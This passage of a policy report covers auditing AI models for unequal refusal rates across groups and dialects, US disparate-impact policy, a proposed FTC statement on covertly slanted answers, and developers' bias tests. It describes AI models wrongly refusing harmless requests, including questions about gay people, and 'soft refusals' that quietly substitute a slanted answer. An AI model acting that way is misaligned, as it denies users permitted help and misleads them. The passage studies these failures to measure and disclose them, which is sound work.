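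To find problems like these, the auditor has to compare impact, meaning how often each group's acceptable requests are refused in real use. But equal impact is a poor target on its own, because even accurate scores can produce unequal rates, and a developer could close a gap by refusing more requests from everyone else. Setting a separate threshold for each group would mean treating people who send the same request differently.

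The two ideas work better in sequence. Developers should fix any gap between properly matched prompts, since there is rarely a good excuse for one. If they find a gap in real traffic, they should look more closely at which requests fail and why. If a rule causes the gap, it is still sensible to apply the test from *Griggs*, which is whether the rule serves a purpose important enough to justify the burden.

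### Washington's view of bias

The US government has moved firmly towards identical treatment. In April 2025 it told agencies by executive order to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, arguing that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. A defender of the doctrine would reply that without it, an employer can keep a useless requirement that shuts people out, as long as nobody can prove intent to discriminate.

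Since the order, developers have less reason to expect a federal agency to ask about uneven results. The order didn't repeal the 1991 statute, though employment law would rarely cover an assistant's refusal to write a birthday toast. Companies can still test their own assistants.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, is considering a different kind of bias. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls the proposal speculative, notes that all but one of its examples are hypothetical, and finds its standard of what consumers reasonably expect too vague. He thinks the Oversight Board's evidence on political refusals deserves more attention.

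As Calvert describes it, the proposal concerns distorted answers, not unequal error rates. It might cover a soft refusal that quietly replaces a factual answer with a slanted one, but probably not an open refusal, because nothing is hidden from the user. A developer might worry that retraining a model to stop refusing harmless questions about gay people would look like an ideological project. Publishing the policy, the test and the results would be a good defence, because the FTC's complaint is about *undisclosed* aims.

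### What developers publish

Developers test for some kinds of unequal treatment. In late 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias that included refusals. Anthropic's used matched pairs of requests from opposing political sides, so the companies know how to run this sort of comparison.

None of the developers' publications discussed in this report breaks down wrongful refusals by dialect or by the group a request is about.

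A useful disclosure would fit on a page and give, for each model version, the number of matched pairs, the rates of open and soft refusal for each dialect or group, the rate of harmful compliance, and the margin of error for each rate. Without the margins of error, a reader can't tell whether a test found no difference because the model is fair or because the test was too small to detect one.
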